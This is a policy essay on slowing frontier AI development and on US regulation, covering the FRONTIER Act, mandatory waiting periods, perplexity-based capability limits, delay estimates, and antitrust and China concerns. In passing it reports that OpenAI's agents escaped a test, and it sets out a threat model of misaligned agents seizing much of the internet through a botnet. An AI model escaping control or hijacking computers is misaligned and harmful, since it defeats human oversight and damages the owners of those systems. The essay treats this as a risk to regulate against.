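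Governments can also misuse standby powers for political ends. Amodei wants the government's power to block models to be limited to four named risks and protected against favouritism. One option in Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. Another would require the agency to go to court before acting, with temporary orders for emergencies. These limits would slow the government down when an evaluator had missed something, but they would make it much harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked.

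The FRONTIER Act would also limit improvised action like the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Its procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish every final order, whereas the June letter was private.

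The bill's weak point is the provisional order. The Secretary could shut down a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and no court could review the order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. By comparison, the whole dispute over Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Congress could let a judge review provisional orders after two weeks without losing lead time, because the model would stay suspended unless the judge ruled otherwise.

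## Slowing AI development to give governments time

Governments can also slow AI development until their rules are ready. In 2026 the heads of most frontier developers asked for some version of this. Under the most concrete proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. These waits would probably delay AGI by only two to five months, and by a year at most. That could help a government that has already passed a law and needs time to carry it out, but would do little for one that hasn't.

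### The proposals of 2026

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI lab employees, followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's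 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Six weeks later Amodei wanted to start at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and the escape of OpenAI's models had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Even in the fast case for a federal bill introduced in January 2027, risk plans and audits would not become enforceable until May 2028.

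Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

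Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella as supporters and Huang as an opponent. The labs probably agreed so quickly because nobody had yet specified how much to slow down.

Amodei became more specific on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements:

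- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

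The FRONTIER Act already contains versions of the first two. The speed limit is new and is the part most directly aimed at gaining time. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

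### Measuring a capability limit

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

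Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores in November. Under his plan, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Unlike the compute thresholds in current laws, these limits wouldn't loosen as developers learned to train equally good models with less computing power. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred loss to compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

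Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the model before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems or write code. Loss is also easy to game, and a cap on it would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap doesn't cover.

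Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress a cap would miss. It compares openly available reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years of progress could then take nearly four, a longer delay than any proposed waiting period would bring. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers would work harder on everything the cap left out.

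Like computing power, perplexity would therefore work better as a way to choose which models to test than as the limit itself.

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's speed limit, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), would for perhaps 60 to 90 days bar anyone from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit doesn't restrict how capable a model may be.

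After training a model, a developer would compare it with its predecessor. If the new model was significantly better, a waiting period would begin, and the developer would block its researchers from using the model to design training methods, write training code or run experiments. The researchers could keep using the previous model. Evaluators would study the new model during the wait, and the agency would extend the restriction if they found something alarming. Otherwise the restriction would end automatically.

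The embedded evaluators would do most of the checking. In September Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. They could interview staff and inspect records of who had used a new model and for what. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord encourages similar outside checks at the other companies. METR's team saw evidence about Anthropic's research that the company then redacted, so to reassure the public, a law would also have to say what evaluators may publish.

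Many activities would be exempt from the wait. Developers could still sell a new model to customers immediately. According to Parekh, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Anthropic's voluntary version lets staff use a model for safety and security work during the wait. Some of these exemptions would be hard to police. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it then became one of the main techniques that made ChatGPT useful. Rivals could also buy access to a newly released model and use it for their own research, unless the seller had to prevent this.

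The phrase "significantly greater" would cause the most trouble. A developer could replace one large release with a series of small ones, none of which counted as significant. Lawmakers could address this by requiring each model to be compared with the best one that had already completed its waiting period, so that small gains would add up.

### How much time it would gain

Suppose AGI is four model generations away and each generation takes six months, so AGI would arrive in December 2028 without any waits. One 90-day wait per generation would add 360 days, delaying AGI until December 2029. With 60-day waits, the delay would be eight months.

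Twelve months is too high a maximum. Developers already use today's best models in their research, so only the three models between now and AGI would have to wait, adding at most nine months. Research would also continue during each wait, using the previous model. If the new model would have made research 25% faster, staff using the old one would get 80% as much done, so each 90-day wait would set progress back 18 days, and three waits would set it back less than two months. If the new model would have doubled the speed, three waits would set progress back about four and a half months.

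Lifland's much more detailed simulations give similar results. They assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges from the AI Futures Project, which has moved its forecast dates by years within months. In the model, AI also takes over research soon. If AI contributes less to research than projected, keeping a new AI model out of the laboratory would delay AI development even less.

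A company could also use the wait to gather more chips and data for its next training run, and so recover some of the lost time. But evaluators might find a problem that justified a much longer wait. The simulations assume a fixed wait, so they leave out this possibility, which may be the most valuable part of the scheme.

These gains are small compared with the lead times, which in the typical case are 30 to 54 months for a federal bill, and 63 months for the EU's AI Act. On the middle weights, AGI has about a 37% chance of arriving before the federal risk plans and audits become enforceable in the typical case. A 12-month delay would reduce that chance to about 24%, but a delay of two to five months would reduce it only to between 32% and 35%.

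The gain also falls short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay in automating nearly all white-collar work grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waits of about seven months. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and has more faith in limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

### What the companies have done voluntarily

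Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that it could get longer. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

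A six-week delay to Anthropic's training run is commercially substantial, but it would hardly delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland's model estimates that they would arrive two to three days later, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the run will start late but with better methods.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic's tools for detecting misuse improve, and more than 100 additional staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Moving staff may do more for safety than the 14-day wait, since a delay is useful only if people work on safety during it.

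*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had stopped its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after a model escaped. OpenAI also says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But pausing training does not delay the release of models that are already trained, and OpenAI released Astra 16 days after Heath's report.

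The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer almost absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a system nobody can stop. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then gain 84 days, even if no research happened during the waits. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's experiment will still be useful because it will show how a company separates safety research from capabilities research, which legislators need to know before they can write the longer wait into law.

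### Regulatory capture and self-policing

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. One reason for suspicion, noted by Scientific American, is that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public. Another is that a general slowdown would help today's leaders stay ahead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November essay, so investors apparently did not expect it to cost the company much.

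The details of the plan fit the accusation less well. It would exempt companies behind the frontier, and whichever company had the best model would lose the most from a wait. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new law. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for the opposite. The embedded evaluators fit the accusation better, since their cost might matter little to Anthropic but a great deal to a new competitor that had just reached the frontier.

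Sacks would prefer that the companies slow down voluntarily. In September he argued for disciplining them through product liability rather than an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Noah rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*).

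Self-policing faces the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in Axios' headline. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each does best by racing while the others wait. If rivals are three months behind, a developer that alone observes a 90-day wait gives up its whole lead. Given this incentive, one would expect Anthropic to do what it did, which was to adopt a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. That decision is also a good argument for a law, whatever one thinks of Amodei's motives.

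### Anthropic's own acceleration

METR found that in October 2026, the month after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is awkward for him but not quite a contradiction. His essay had said that progress was speeding up at Anthropic and elsewhere, and a company can want a rule for everyone and still compete without one.

Suppose Anthropic now takes six months to make the progress that used to take 12. If research stopped completely during each wait, Anthropic would still move almost 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period with a 14-day wait per generation, and a third faster with a 90-day wait. Even the strictest wait that Amodei proposes as a starting point would therefore only reduce the acceleration, leaving Anthropic faster than it was in 2025.

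### Competition with China

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China's. A delay of two to five months would use up part of that lead, and a full year all of it. Amodei responds, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States can still take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and related technology. If those controls work, they would gain time without delaying any American company's research.

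Lifland thinks this is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so the United States and China would have to agree on it. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan follows from his estimate of the danger, but it would require the United States to stop before China had promised anything, and the talks between them have so far produced no limit on what either side may build. Unlike a wait of 60 to 90 days, a pause of several years is too long to adopt without China's agreement.

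### Antitrust law

AI companies may violate American antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. The law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily count as one. Arguing that the agreement is for safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

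Pachocki's plan partly avoids the antitrust problem because each developer would adopt the limits individually. Companies may lawfully make the same choice for their own reasons, but a developer that publicly promises to wait if its rivals do comes close to making an agreement with them. A law requiring every developer to wait would remove the problem.

The president also has a faster option in the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a legal defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate medical supplies in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Nobody has tested whether a slowdown in AI would qualify, and companies could still leave the agreement.

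### A slowdown needs fast government too

A binding wait would give governments more time to legislate, but they would first have to pass a law imposing it. In the example where AGI is due in December 2028, Congress could add a 90-day wait to the FRONTIER Act that applies as soon as the president signs. In the fast case, the president signs in May 2027, early enough for the wait to cover all three models before AGI. A delay of two to five months would then move AGI to between February and May 2029. Independent verification becomes enforceable in February 2029, so the wait could be just long enough for the evaluators to be in place before AGI.

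In the typical case, the president signs in July 2028, a month after the last pre-AGI model is finished. The wait could then gain at most two months, and independent verification would still be more than two years away. A wait provides less extra time to slower governments, which need it more.

Congress could make the waiting period apply sooner by writing a simple version into the statute, with a fixed 90 days and a short list of forbidden uses, and letting an agency refine the definitions later. It could also have the waiting period take effect only once models passed a test of automated research. Either approach would give the agency some extra months to write its other rules. But a bill typically takes 18 months to pass, and until then development would slow only if the companies agreed to it themselves.
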